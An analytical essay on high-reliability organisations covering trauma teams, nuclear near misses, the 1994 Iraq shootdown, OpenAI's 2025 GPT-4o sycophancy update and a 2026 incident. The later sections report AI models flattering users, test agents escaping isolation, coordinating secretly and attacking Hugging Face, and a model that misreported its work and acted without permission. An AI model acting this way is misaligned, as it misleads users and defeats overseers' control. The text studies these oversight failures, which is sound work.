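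In one case, a helicopter brought in someone injured in a car accident, and the team gathered round immediately. The attending surgeon strolled in a few minutes later, glanced at the patient and said nothing. He sat down with a soda about eight feet from the end of the bed and began writing notes in a chart while the fellow led the team.

A few minutes later the patient moaned several times in pain. The surgeon put down his drink, joined the fellow at the bedside, asked some questions and told the team to carry out particular tests and procedures. Then he went back to his chair, notes and soda, and the fellow took over again.

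Klein and colleagues call this dynamic delegation. A senior doctor hands active leadership of the team to a junior one and takes it back, sometimes more than once while the team treats one patient. The surgeon in the chair looked idle, but he was close enough to hear the patient and had evidently been listening. Officers on an aircraft carrier also keep watching after someone else has taken over a decision.

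The researchers identified several things that senior doctors consider when deciding who should lead.

| Cue | Senior doctor hands over or stays back | Senior doctor takes the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | The patient is stable | The patient may die without immediate treatment |
| Novelty | Junior doctors know this kind of injury | The injury is unfamiliar to them |
| Trust in the junior doctor | The junior has a sensible plan and has done well before | The junior is new, struggling or missing something |
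| Trust in oneself | The senior could correct any mistake the junior might make | The senior is less sure of being able to correct it |

One surgeon said he let residents do only what he could put right if they got it wrong. A fellow described giving residents "enough rope to hang themselves but not enough to hang the patient". Senior doctors also differ in temperament. Some like to do everything themselves and others prefer to stay back, so who leads depends on which surgeon is on duty as well as on what the patient needs.

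A senior doctor rarely needs to make a formal announcement to take back the lead. They may come closer, ask more questions or speak more firmly, and the others begin to follow. Residents told the researchers that they step aside when this happens.

### Why a clear hierarchy can let authority move

At the trauma centre, leadership moves from one person to another, and rank determines who can assign it. An attending surgeon can always overrule a fellow, and a fellow can always overrule a resident, but never the reverse. A resident can therefore lead without first winning an argument, and a surgeon can take over without implying that the resident has failed. A team without clear ranks would have to negotiate each change, which would take too long when a patient is bleeding to death.

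This may also explain why these teams have less conflict than Greer and colleagues' findings suggest. Their meta-analysis found that hierarchy does more harm when the ranking can change, but nobody at the centre can rise from resident to surgeon during a resuscitation. Residents also know that they will leave soon and may be attending surgeons one day. *A Meta-Analysis of Different Forms of Shared Leadership-Team Performance Relations* found a positive relationship between shared leadership and team performance across 3,198 teams. People at the trauma centre share leadership even though they differ in rank.

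Leadership at the trauma centre moves up the ranks as a case becomes more urgent, whereas on a flight deck many decisions move down the ranks as the pace increases. Both follow the principle of deferring to expertise, but at the centre the most senior surgeon is usually also the one who has treated the most patients. An organisation therefore needs to work out who has the expertise before it can use this principle to decide whether authority should move up or down.

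Nurses are the exception at the trauma centre. They rank below the residents, but many have worked there for years and know more about the unit's routines. Surgeons let them act with unusual independence. If a resident is making a mistake, a nurse may fetch the attending surgeon or tell the resident to stop. One surgeon says residents complain every month that the nurses have too much power, but thinks the nurses need it to protect the patients.

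The system is much weaker when the attending surgeon makes the mistake. A nurse can use the hierarchy to deal with a resident by fetching the surgeon, but she has nobody comparable to fetch when the surgeon is wrong. Although dynamic delegation protects patients from inexperienced doctors, it would not have stopped the KLM captain at Tenerife, whose crew also knew who was in charge.

Klein and colleagues interviewed 33 people and spent more than 250 hours watching the treatment of about 175 patients. They saw few conflicts or errors, but they had no medical training, stood about ten feet from the bed and relied mainly on the interviews. In the second round they showed people their provisional conclusions and asked whether these were right, which may have encouraged agreement. They studied only one centre and did not compare different teams' results, so they cannot say whether patients do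 better when senior doctors delegate in this way, and they do not claim to have found the best way to run a trauma unit.

They also doubt that it suits a team whose members all have to learn something new. Edmondson, Bohmer and Pisano had found that heart surgery teams adopting an unfamiliar procedure benefited when their leaders played down differences in status. A senior surgeon can take over from a resident because he has done the operation many times, but when the procedure is new to everyone, he may need the nurse to tell him what she has noticed.

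## Nuclear weapons and a friendly-fire shootdown: the case against the theory

The American armed forces gave high-reliability researchers their best-known example, the aircraft carrier. They also provided two of the strongest cases against the theory: the handling of nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and a 1994 incident in which two American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over Iraq.

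In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used formerly classified archives to compare high-reliability theory with Perrow's theory of normal accidents. He chose nuclear command because it should have favoured high-reliability theory. Its leaders badly wanted to avoid accidents, it had plenty of money, and its staff were disciplined and constantly trained. Nobody had ever set off a nuclear weapon by accident. If Perrow's theory explained events better even there, that would be strong evidence for it. With no catastrophe to explain, Sagan looked for near misses and asked which theory would have predicted them.

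| | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Safety as a goal | Leaders can put it first | It always competes with other goals |
| Backup systems | They make a reliable whole out of unreliable parts | They add hidden interactions and encourage people to take risks |
| Training and discipline | They prepare people to act well on their own | They cannot prepare people for what nobody has imagined |
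| Learning | Organisations learn from errors and simulations | Blame, secrecy and false reports get in the way |

Sagan's own comparison appears in *High reliability organizations* (2019), a blog post that asks whether such an organisation is "more chimera than reality".

### A test tape and a satellite

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Most American warning radars faced north, towards the Soviet Union, so the Air Force hurriedly turned a few others towards Cuba. One of these was at Moorestown, New Jersey.

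Shortly before 9 a.m. on 28 October, the Moorestown operators told NORAD, the command that defends North America against air attack, that a missile from Cuba would hit the area near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. Nothing exploded. The operators had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon, and they had confused the two. Another unit would normally have told them to expect the satellite, but that unit had other work during the crisis. The neighbouring radars that should have confirmed or contradicted the report were not operating.

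High-reliability theory would predict that overlapping radars and well-drilled operators would catch a false signal, while Perrow's theory would predict that hastily added equipment and drills would interact in ways nobody had planned. Perrow's explains the false alarm better, because the alarm arose partly from an exercise meant to prepare the operators for a real attack. But NORAD's officers took no irreversible step before 9:02 passed, as high-reliability theory would predict of trained people with an ambiguous signal. Nobody can know what they would have done if the tape had simulated dozens of missiles.

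### The bomber over Thule

Thule Air Base, in north-west Greenland, had one of the giant radars that would give the first warning of a Soviet missile attack. The Soviet Union might destroy it at the start of a war, but a broken communications link could look much the same from the United States. The military therefore added sensors near the base to report a nuclear explosion, and had the crew of a B-52 bomber circle overhead to see whether the base was still there. The bomber was also part of the force that stayed in the air ready for war, so it carried four hydrogen bombs.

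On 21 January 1968, foam cushions stowed near a heating vent in the bomber caught fire. The seven crew members had to abandon the aircraft, and six survived. The bomber crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from the base. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

Sagan asked what officers in the United States would have seen if the bomber had hit the radar station and one of its bombs had exploded. They would have lost the radar, the communications link and the bomber at the same time, while the sensors detected a nuclear explosion. This would have looked like a Soviet attack.

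Engineers call this a common-mode failure, meaning that one event defeats several safeguards at once. At Thule, that event could have been the crash of an aircraft that was itself one of the safeguards. Suppose each of three warning systems wrongly indicates an attack once in a thousand days. If their errors are independent, all three will do so on the same day once in a billion days. But if a single crash could set off all three, the real risk depends mostly on how likely that crash is.

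High-reliability theory would predict that the bomber made a false warning less likely, and it would have done so if a cable had broken. Perrow's theory would predict that the bomber also created a new danger its planners had missed, and Sagan argued that it did. The accident was real, but the path from it to war is Sagan's reconstruction, and a false warning would also have required a crash in the wrong place and a nuclear explosion that the bombs' designers had tried to prevent.

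### Secrecy, loyalty and bad news

In a conference paper, *Limits of safety*, Sagan lists three conditions that limit safety in nuclear organisations. Redundant devices produce hidden common-mode failures, tight coupling makes failures spread quickly, and the "parochial interests" of an organisation's members limit what it learns from accidents and near misses. Perrow had already emphasised complexity and coupling, so Sagan's main addition was the argument about interests.

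A commander whose career depends on a clean record has a reason to describe a near miss as proof that the safeguards worked, or to leave it out of his report. Secrecy makes this easier, because outsiders cannot check the report and people in other commands never hear of the problem. In November 1979, seventeen years after Moorestown, NORAD's live screens again showed a simulated attack as a real one. Officers found the mistake within minutes by checking directly with the radar and satellite stations. Their backup worked much better this time, but nobody had made sure that training exercises stayed out of the live warning system.

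Discipline can have a similar effect. High-reliability researchers admired how thoroughly the Navy trained its crews and taught them shared values. Sagan thought the intense loyalty this produced could also make people protect their unit, distrust outside experts and keep embarrassing news from their superiors. The carrier studies partly contradict him, since sailors won praise for reporting their own mistakes. But they also found that naval officers were reluctant to say they were not ready, which is closer to what Sagan described.

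Nuclear organisations did learn some things. Soon after the Thule crash, the United States stopped routinely keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air. Sagan's documents show that learning was slow and uneven, but he could not compare its pace with that of other organisations, and his archives contain only recorded incidents.

### Twenty-six deaths over Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies banned Iraqi aircraft from northern Iraq to protect Kurdish refugees. The crew of an AWACS, a large radar aircraft, controlled the allied aircraft there. On 14 April 1994, two US Army Black Hawk helicopters were carrying allied officers and Kurdish representatives through this no-fly zone when two US Air Force F-15 fighters arrived to check it for hostile aircraft.

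The fighter pilots found two slow aircraft on their radar and twice reported them to the AWACS. Their electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft gave no consistent result. Each pilot flew past once, probably too fast and too far away to see the markings. The lead pilot mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hinds, a Russian-made type. About eight minutes after the first radar contact, the two pilots shot down both helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard.

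GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a report by the investigative arm of the US Congress, reviews the military's investigations. The AWACS crew knew the helicopters were in the area, but the fighter pilots did not. Several people could have prevented the shootdown.

| Who | What they knew or could do | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Task force staff on the ground | The commander of the Army's coordination centre in Iraq, which the helicopters served, had phoned about the flight the night before | Apparently passed nothing on to the fighter pilots or the AWACS |
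| AWACS controller for flights to and from the zone | Had spoken to the helicopter crews and tracked them | Did not tell them to change their radio frequency or identification code |
| AWACS controller for the zone | Had seen the helicopters on his screen before they flew behind mountains | Said he had no contact there, then that he had one, but not that it might be friendly |
| AWACS senior director | Heard that the pilot had identified two Hinds | Gave no guidance |
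| Airborne Command Element, an officer aboard the AWACS | Could order the fighters to stop | "I did nothing," he said later |
| Second F-15 pilot | By his first account, had not identified the helicopters | Said he saw two, then fired when told to |

In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Snook, an army officer who studied organisations, examined why so many trained people did so little. One of his headings is "When Everyone's Responsible No One Is". When investigators asked the senior director who was responsible for tracking the helicopters, he answered, "No one is responsible." Several officers were watching the same screens, so each could assume that another was tracking the helicopters.

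Snook calls the belief that more people make a check safer "the fallacy of social redundancy". If one careful person catches 90 per cent of mistakes, two working independently will miss only 1 per cent. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and catches only 60 per cent, together they will miss 16 per cent, more than the 10 per cent that one careful person would miss. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a dozen sailors listening to an arresting-gear setting may be much safer than a dozen officers watching a radar screen. The sailors all know what to listen for and that they are expected to react, whereas the AWACS crew did not agree on whether the helicopters were their job.

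### Practical drift

Snook also asked how the task force had reached this state over three years without anybody deciding to make it less safe. He attributed it to practical drift, in which what people do locally slowly moves away from the written procedure.

Planners first write strict rules for the worst case, when every unit's actions affect the others. On most days the units depend on each other very little, so the rules seem excessive. Each unit adapts them to its own work, which saves time and does no visible harm, and newcomers learn the adapted version. But each unit still assumes that the others are following the original rules. When the units suddenly depend on each other again, their adapted rules conflict.

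Leveson, Allen and Storey give several examples from the shootdown in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*. The written order barred allied aircraft from the zone until fighters had searched it. Officials had made an exception for helicopters flying to Zakhu, a town just inside the zone, because they went there so often, but nobody told the fighter pilots. The helicopter crews stayed on a different radio frequency from the fighters because their radios lacked the fighters' anti-jamming equipment. Their commanders regarded the separate frequency as a safety measure. The fighter pilots' instructions didn't include switching to a mode the Black Hawk crews could hear, and the Army fitted new radios only after the shootdown. Six months before it, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters were locking their radar onto them too often.

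Practical drift resembles the normalisation of deviance at NASA, but people at NASA knew about the foam and repeatedly discussed and accepted it. Over Iraq, each unit's adaptation could be reasonable on its own, and the danger was that other units didn't know about it, so a review of any single unit might have found little wrong.

The theory's supporters have to explain why the task force would have looked highly reliable the day before the shootdown. It had completed about 27,000 aeroplane flights and 1,400 helicopter flights, so it would arguably have passed Roberts's test of having avoided catastrophic failure despite tens of thousands of chances for it. Supporters can reply that a good record is not enough and that the AWACS crew lacked the carrier crews' shared picture of the work. That fairly describes what went wrong, but somebody would have had to notice it beforehand.

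Snook's explanation is not the only one. According to an official cited by Leveson, Allen and Storey, investigators identified more than 130 mistakes, enough to support several different explanations. Task force officials told GAO that the fighter pilots lacked discipline. About a week before the shootdown, F-15 pilots had at first ignored an order to break off an interception. Commanders had just repeated the rule that pilots must report unknown aircraft to the Airborne Command Element, but the two pilots did not do so on the day of the shootdown. Officials also described an intense rivalry with F-16 pilots, who were due in the zone soon afterwards. These findings suggest that the task force needed more discipline, whereas Sagan worried about excessive discipline.

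### The argument between the two schools

Sagan's book led to an exchange in the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* in 1994. La Porte complained that Sagan had made a straw man of the Berkeley group. He said they had described how some unusual organisations worked and had never claimed that good management could prevent every accident. He also thought the two schools were asking different questions. Perrow considered the disagreement real and welcomed Sagan's emphasis on interests and power as an improvement to his own theory. In his reply, Sagan called for a political theory of reliability, which would address who gains and loses when an organisation admits to trouble.

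La Porte's defence works, but it limits the theory's practical use. If researchers only described how certain organisations behave, Sagan's near misses do not refute their account. But a hospital manager then has little reason to expect that copying those organisations will save patients.

The near misses do not settle the matter because, as Leveson and colleagues point out in their 2009 critique, readers can take them as evidence of either extraordinary luck or strong defences. The absence of an accidental nuclear explosion doesn't settle it either. If the chance of one were 1 per cent a year, there would still be about a 45 per cent chance of having none in eighty years.

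Perrow's theory also fits the accident record poorly. Leveson and colleagues note that he put aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most dangerous systems, although their accident rates are low. Mining, which he rated as less complex and less tightly coupled, has killed many people. Perrow admitted that he might have judged some systems' complexity partly from how often they had accidents, which would make the theory circular. Hopkins goes further in *Issues in safety science*, saying that normal accident theory fails to explain any real accident. Sagan's evidence can therefore count against high-reliability theory without proving Perrow right.

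### Which organisations count

Hopkins (2009) objects in *The Problem of Defining High Reliability Organisations* that researchers have no definition that would clearly exclude any organisation. A definition based on a good safety record would have to specify how good, and compared with what. *What do we really know about HROs*, a short review for companies, describes the first high-reliability organisations as nearly error-free "in the researchers' view in any case".

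Some researchers have instead defined these organisations by how they work. This avoids arguments about accident rates, but if an organisation counts as highly reliable because its members are mindful, the claim that mindfulness makes organisations reliable is true by definition and cannot be tested.

One reply is that high reliability is an ideal that organisations approach to different degrees. The Safety Organizing Scale, the survey of nurses' habits, partly supports this view because it scores each hospital unit, so nobody has to decide which units qualify. Researchers can then test whether units with higher scores do less harm. But the scale measures habits, so Hopkins's objection still applies when someone calls a whole hospital or company an HRO.

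### Reliability and safety

The most far-reaching objection comes from Leveson and colleagues, who define reliability as the probability that a part does what its designers specified, and safety as freedom from unacceptable losses. A factory can produce chemicals very reliably while poisoning its neighbours, and a factory that was never built is perfectly safe even though it produces nothing.

An accident can therefore happen when every part works. As NASA's Mars Polar Lander descended in 1999, its legs unfolded and produced a brief, normal signal. The software's designers had been told that such a signal meant the lander had touched down, so the software shut off the engines too early. The legs, software and engines all met their specifications. A second copy of each would not have helped, because the designers had failed to consider how the parts would affect each other.

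Leveson and colleagues make a similar point about front-line workers. A sailor on a carrier can stop a landing without seeing the whole operation because stopping is nearly always safe. At a busy airport, however, pilots who abandoned a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Pilots cannot see that danger from the cockpit, so somebody has to remove it by changing the procedures or the runways. Deference to expertise works badly when nobody close to the problem knows enough about the whole operation. The F-15 pilots had the closest view of the helicopters, but the AWACS crew had information that would have saved the people aboard.

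They also doubt that other organisations can copy the original cases. La Porte and Consolini described organisations with almost complete technical knowledge and stable processes, whereas most companies must work with new technology and compete for customers. Air traffic controllers exist mainly to keep aircraft apart, so safety rarely conflicts with their purpose. Even the Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which Leveson and colleagues admire, has the narrow aim of stopping submarines from flooding.

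Leveson and colleagues say that peacetime flying on carriers involved no conflict with safety, but the Berkeley researchers saw risks rise when the Navy shortened a crew's training to save money. Crews also turned over constantly, which made them less stable than their equipment. These findings weaken the claim that carriers were a uniquely easy case. They do not answer the objection that reliability and safety are different, and the theory's name still makes the two easy to confuse.

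Leveson and colleagues prefer to start from the losses an organisation must prevent, then work out who controls each danger, what those people need to know and how they would find out that a control had weakened. They used this approach to model NASA's plans to return people to the Moon. In the model, trying to speed up development caused so much rework that the schedule improved by less than 2 per cent, and the resulting design was much less safe. This result comes from a simulation, so it depends on their assumptions and isn't evidence that organisations using the method have fewer accidents.

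### Reading accidents backwards

Leveson and colleagues also object that the theory was built on studies of successes. Its supporters can answer that accident researchers have the opposite problem, since Sagan and Snook began with things that had gone wrong. Both criticisms are fair. Snook, for example, would not have studied a group that drifted from its rules but never had an accident.

A related criticism is that anyone can explain an accident afterwards as a loss of mindfulness. The Black Hawk case can easily be described as a failure of all five processes. Commanders neglected the helicopter pilots' complaints, the lead pilot matched what he saw to a familiar shape, the AWACS crew lost track of the flight, nobody recovered from the mistake in time, and the pilots did not consult the officer who could have stopped them. If the lead pilot had made a second pass and seen the American flags,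 the same three years of work could have served as examples of resilience.

The hospital surveys partly address both criticisms, because Vogus and Sutcliffe did not choose units based on their records and collected the survey responses before counting errors. The results could have contradicted the theory but did not. However, the studies relied on reported errors, so Sagan's point about self-protection applies to them too.

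The surveys are a much weaker answer to Perrow, Snook and Leveson. Medication errors and falls are common enough to count, and most happen within one unit, whereas Sagan's near misses were rare and involved several organisations. No survey of that kind has followed enough nuclear commands for long enough to compare their accidents. A unit's score also reveals little about whether its habits will fit with those of the units it works with. For example, the helicopter crews and the AWACS crew might each have rated their own teamwork highly on the morning of 14 April.

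## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: expert testers outweighed by metrics

In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released an update that combined several changes, each of which had looked like an improvement. Together they seem to have made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. Similarly, each unit's habits over Iraq had made sense on their own, but nobody saw how badly they fitted together. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had sensed a problem before the release, but the company went ahead because its measurements were good. It began withdrawing the update four days later.

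OpenAI gave its account in two posts that spring. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives another, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for The New York Times. OpenAI had little reason to invent a mistake, but it chose which details to publish. Some of the employees spoke anonymously, and people tend to remember their own warnings as clearer than they were.

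### How OpenAI reviewed an update

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write replies. In early 2025 the default model was GPT-4o, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated the model. Engineers first train it on examples of good answers. The model then writes its own answers, which are rated, and further training makes it more likely to produce the kinds that rate highly. The ratings combine several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Changing the weight of one signal can alter the model's whole manner.

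Before a release, staff put the new version through four kinds of check.

| Check | How it works | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Staff run the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, conversation and personality | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Experienced model designers talk with the model and judge how it behaves | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
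| Safety tests | Staff check whether the model would help a malicious user, and how it answers questions on subjects such as suicide | Good enough to proceed |
| A/B test | A small group of users gets the new version, and staff compare their ratings and usage with other users' | Users preferred it and came back more often |

A bad result in the safety tests could block a release, but those tests mostly covered deliberate misuse. OpenAI also had some tests for deception and made-up facts, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. None of the checks tested specifically for sycophancy. The expert testing, which staff called a "vibe check", was meant to catch problems that automated tests and A/B tests might miss.

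### From the first signs to the withdrawal

In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders began receiving odd emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked some of his staff to look into the emails. At the time, the company searched conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations, but not for signs of distress, so it could not tell how common such exchanges were.

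Meanwhile, engineers were building many candidate versions of the next update. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those that scored best on intelligence and safety went to an A/B test, which a version known internally as HH clearly won. The Model Behavior team, which looked after ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH, and one member said it felt off because it was too eager to prolong the conversation and praised users extravagantly.

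The two accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if people discussed the problem among themselves and then described it more vaguely in the formal review. If so, the people deciding on the release may have received a weaker warning than the testers could have given.

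OpenAI says it considered holding the update back based only on the testers' judgment, but decided to launch because the users who had tried it liked it. Neither account names who made the decision. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI's staff agreed that something was wrong. That night they changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and on Monday they began restoring an earlier version. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* reports that all users had the earlier version by late Tuesday.

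The recovery was quick but incomplete. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published that Tuesday, described the restored version as more balanced. But Altman had already said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included the restored version, which dated from March. OpenAI kept it because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding.

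The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases do not prove that ChatGPT caused the crises, and they are weak evidence about HH in particular, because it was public for only a few days. But they suggest that going back one version was not enough.

### What the good numbers could not show

Rank does not seem to have held the testers back. They had a recognised place in the review, their doubts reached the people making the decision, and neither account describes anyone telling them to keep quiet. In that respect they were better off than Rodney Rocha at NASA, who did not send his angriest email. But they had only an impression, while several measurements favoured the update, and OpenAI had no rule for how much weight to give that impression. Like NASA's engineers, who had to prove that the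 foam was dangerous, the testers needed evidence that the existing tests could not supply.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let automated tests and A/B tests overrule the expert testers' "vibe checks". This is a fair summary, but the testers' warning should have changed how people interpreted the results of those tests, as well as counting against them.

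People might prefer a new version and return to it more often because it helps them more or because it flatters them, and the A/B test could not show which. The testers' description of HH suggested flattery. If they were right, OpenAI should have expected a good A/B result, so that result was poor evidence against them. The automated tests were also weak evidence, since none of them measured sycophancy.

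The A/B test also shared a weakness with the training. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI later concluded had probably made the model more agreeable. The A/B test used the same kind of clicks. If users reward flattery, training on their clicks produces a flattering model, and testing with their clicks gives it a high score. Sagan found a similar flaw at Thule, where one crash could have disabled several safeguards at once. The expert testers were OpenAI's only check on the model's manner that didn't depend on what users enjoyed in the short term.

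Reluctance to simplify would have meant asking why users liked HH before treating their approval as a sign of quality. OpenAI had reason to ask. Fortune noted that the company's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already ruled out flattery. Some staff had also warned that relying too much on user feedback could make the model unsafe, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Low reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (2025).

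It is less clear that OpenAI failed to defer to expertise, because its managers could say they had deferred to the users. Users know best whether they enjoy a conversation, but they are poorly placed to judge whether weeks of praise will be good for them, and after only a few days with a new version they cannot yet report the effect. The testers did not know the long-term effects either, but they knew how the model was supposed to behave and had noticed that it was behaving differently.

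### How often the testers are right

OpenAI's decision looks more reasonable if testers often feel that something is off and are usually wrong, because a company that stopped for every vague doubt might never release anything. The researcher Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects, his newsletter about AI, that models often feel odd during development and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with them. He writes that relying on such judgements "feels risky".

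This warning is well known because it turned out to be right. OpenAI would have had no reason to publish a post about an update that its testers disliked but users enjoyed without harm. Accident files have the same bias, since they rarely include cases in which a first officer's worry was groundless.

Settling the matter would require knowing how often the testers object to good updates as well as bad ones. As an invented example, suppose that five out of 100 updates have a serious fault and the testers object to four of those five.

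| | Testers who rarely object | Testers who often object |
|---|---|---|
| Objections to the 5 faulty updates | 4 | 4 |
| Objections to the 95 sound updates | 6 | 50 |
| Share of objections that are right | 40% | 7% |

If a faulty launch does ten times as much damage as a delay, and the delay is long enough to find the fault, delaying is worthwhile if more than 10 per cent of objections are right. OpenAI should then listen to the first group of testers and usually overrule the second, although both catch the same faults. The most useful figure would be the share of objections that are right when the measurements look good, since that is when somebody has to choose between them.

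Neither of OpenAI's posts gives such figures, and collecting them from launches alone would be slow, because the company counted only five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year. But engineers produce many candidates for each update. Testers could record their opinion of each candidate, and how sure they are, before seeing any user data. People who hadn't seen those opinions could later look for faults. Versions the company held back would be harder to judge, though volunteers could try them. The record should also include faults the testers missed. If they had approved the March version, for example, that would count against them.

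Even without this record, OpenAI could have delayed the update for a few days, rather than cancelling it or releasing it to everyone, to ask the testers which replies bothered them and check whether HH produced such replies more often than the previous version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was already working on tests for sycophancy, and that Anthropic, a rival AI developer, had created one in 2022. A short delay would probably have done little harm, as is usually true of an unnecessary wave-off on a carrier, particularly since OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle. An update is easy to withdraw, which is a reason to release it and watch what happens, but hundreds of millions of people may use it first.

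### What OpenAI promised and what followed

On 2 May, OpenAI said the launch had been "the wrong call". It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence came from "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" and A/B tests looked good. This would make testers' judgement count for more than it had in April, although OpenAI did not say that a tester could stop a launch or how many would have to object. The company also promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release review, let some volunteers try new versions early, give more weight to expert testing, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

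OpenAI's later models seem to flatter people less. The company says that GPT-5, released in August 2025, reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. The article also cites outside studies that found that GPT-5.2 was much safer than GPT-4o and that a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was less likely to reinforce delusions. These results do not show whether OpenAI's testers gained more influence, because better training and tests could also have produced them.

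The commercial pressure behind the April decision returned within months. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, many users found it cold, and OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers. In October 2025 Turley told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and circulated a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. In December, Altman wrote in a memo that the company should make "better use of user signals", the kind of feedback that had contributed to the problem in April. OpenAI told the Journal that it balanced such feedback with expert review and had adjusted its training so that the feedback would not have too much influence. The Journal also reported that executives had overruled employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 so they could improve it, but did not say that these employees had found a fault in the model's behaviour.

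OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, citing falling use. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, drawing on the Journal, reports that officials had also said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was hard to contain.

The best evidence that behaviour can now block a release came in September 2026. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that OpenAI cancelled the model's planned October launch because it had got worse in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Deception was on OpenAI's 2025 list of reasons to block a launch, so the company appears to have kept that part of its promise. A stricter test would be a model that scored well on every measurement but that OpenAI held back because its testers thought something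 was off. No such case seems to have become public.

OpenAI still put release dates ahead of some staff warnings about other matters. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed executives about weak security months before OpenAI's AI systems escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. The executives told them that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models would come out on time.

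## The OpenAI agent incident of July 2026: early signals and who understood them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run programs and work on long tasks. Several groups at OpenAI saw signs of trouble over about six weeks, but the people who led the response in early July did not know what the others had found. With the GPT-4o update, by contrast, the testers' doubts had reached the people who decided on the launch.

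The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI runs it with some safeguards switched off, to see what a model can do. Each agent was supposed to work alone. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

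Almost everything known about what OpenAI's staff did comes from OpenAI. On 26 August, it published a detailed chronology in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR's report, published the same day, adds little on this point. Its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. OpenAI's own investigation was outside their remit, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for a review of 7 to 13 July only. METR says the period began on 26 June, but nearly all the agent records it read were from 7 July or later. By then, OpenAI's staff had made most of the decisions that matter here.

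The record of the incident is much less detailed than the one for Columbia, where investigators had emails and meeting transcripts. OpenAI chose what to include and named no one within the company.

### Who knew what

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent was using a message board, and there had been forbidden internet access | OpenAI does not say |
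| 27 June | On-call response staff | Agents taking ExploitGym were using a message board and moving through the internal network | Advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5–6 July | Incident responders and their leaders | A shared service had crashed, with signs that an intruder had full control of it. The leaders did not know about the message board | Took the service offline, closed the known gaps and rebuilt it |
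| 7 July | OpenAI does not say | The repairs were in place | Resumed the hacking tests |
| 17 July | Staff in contact with Hugging Face | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | Asked whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | Incident responders | An alert about unusual use of credentials led back to ExploitGym | Began stopping the test |
| 20 July | Incident responders | Credentials in the agents' files matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |

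The team that noticed the agents in late May saw that they were communicating when they should have been working alone, and that some had reached the internet. These were the two things that mattered most in July. OpenAI does not identify the team or say what it did with this knowledge, so the team may have told nobody, or told somebody who did nothing. It is also unclear whether the team could have stopped the work. An escape that does no obvious harm is a near miss, which an organisation preoccupied with failure would follow up. OpenAI's investigators later found that agents had also used Hugging Face's site without permission on 26 May, in work that OpenAI says was unrelated to the July attack.

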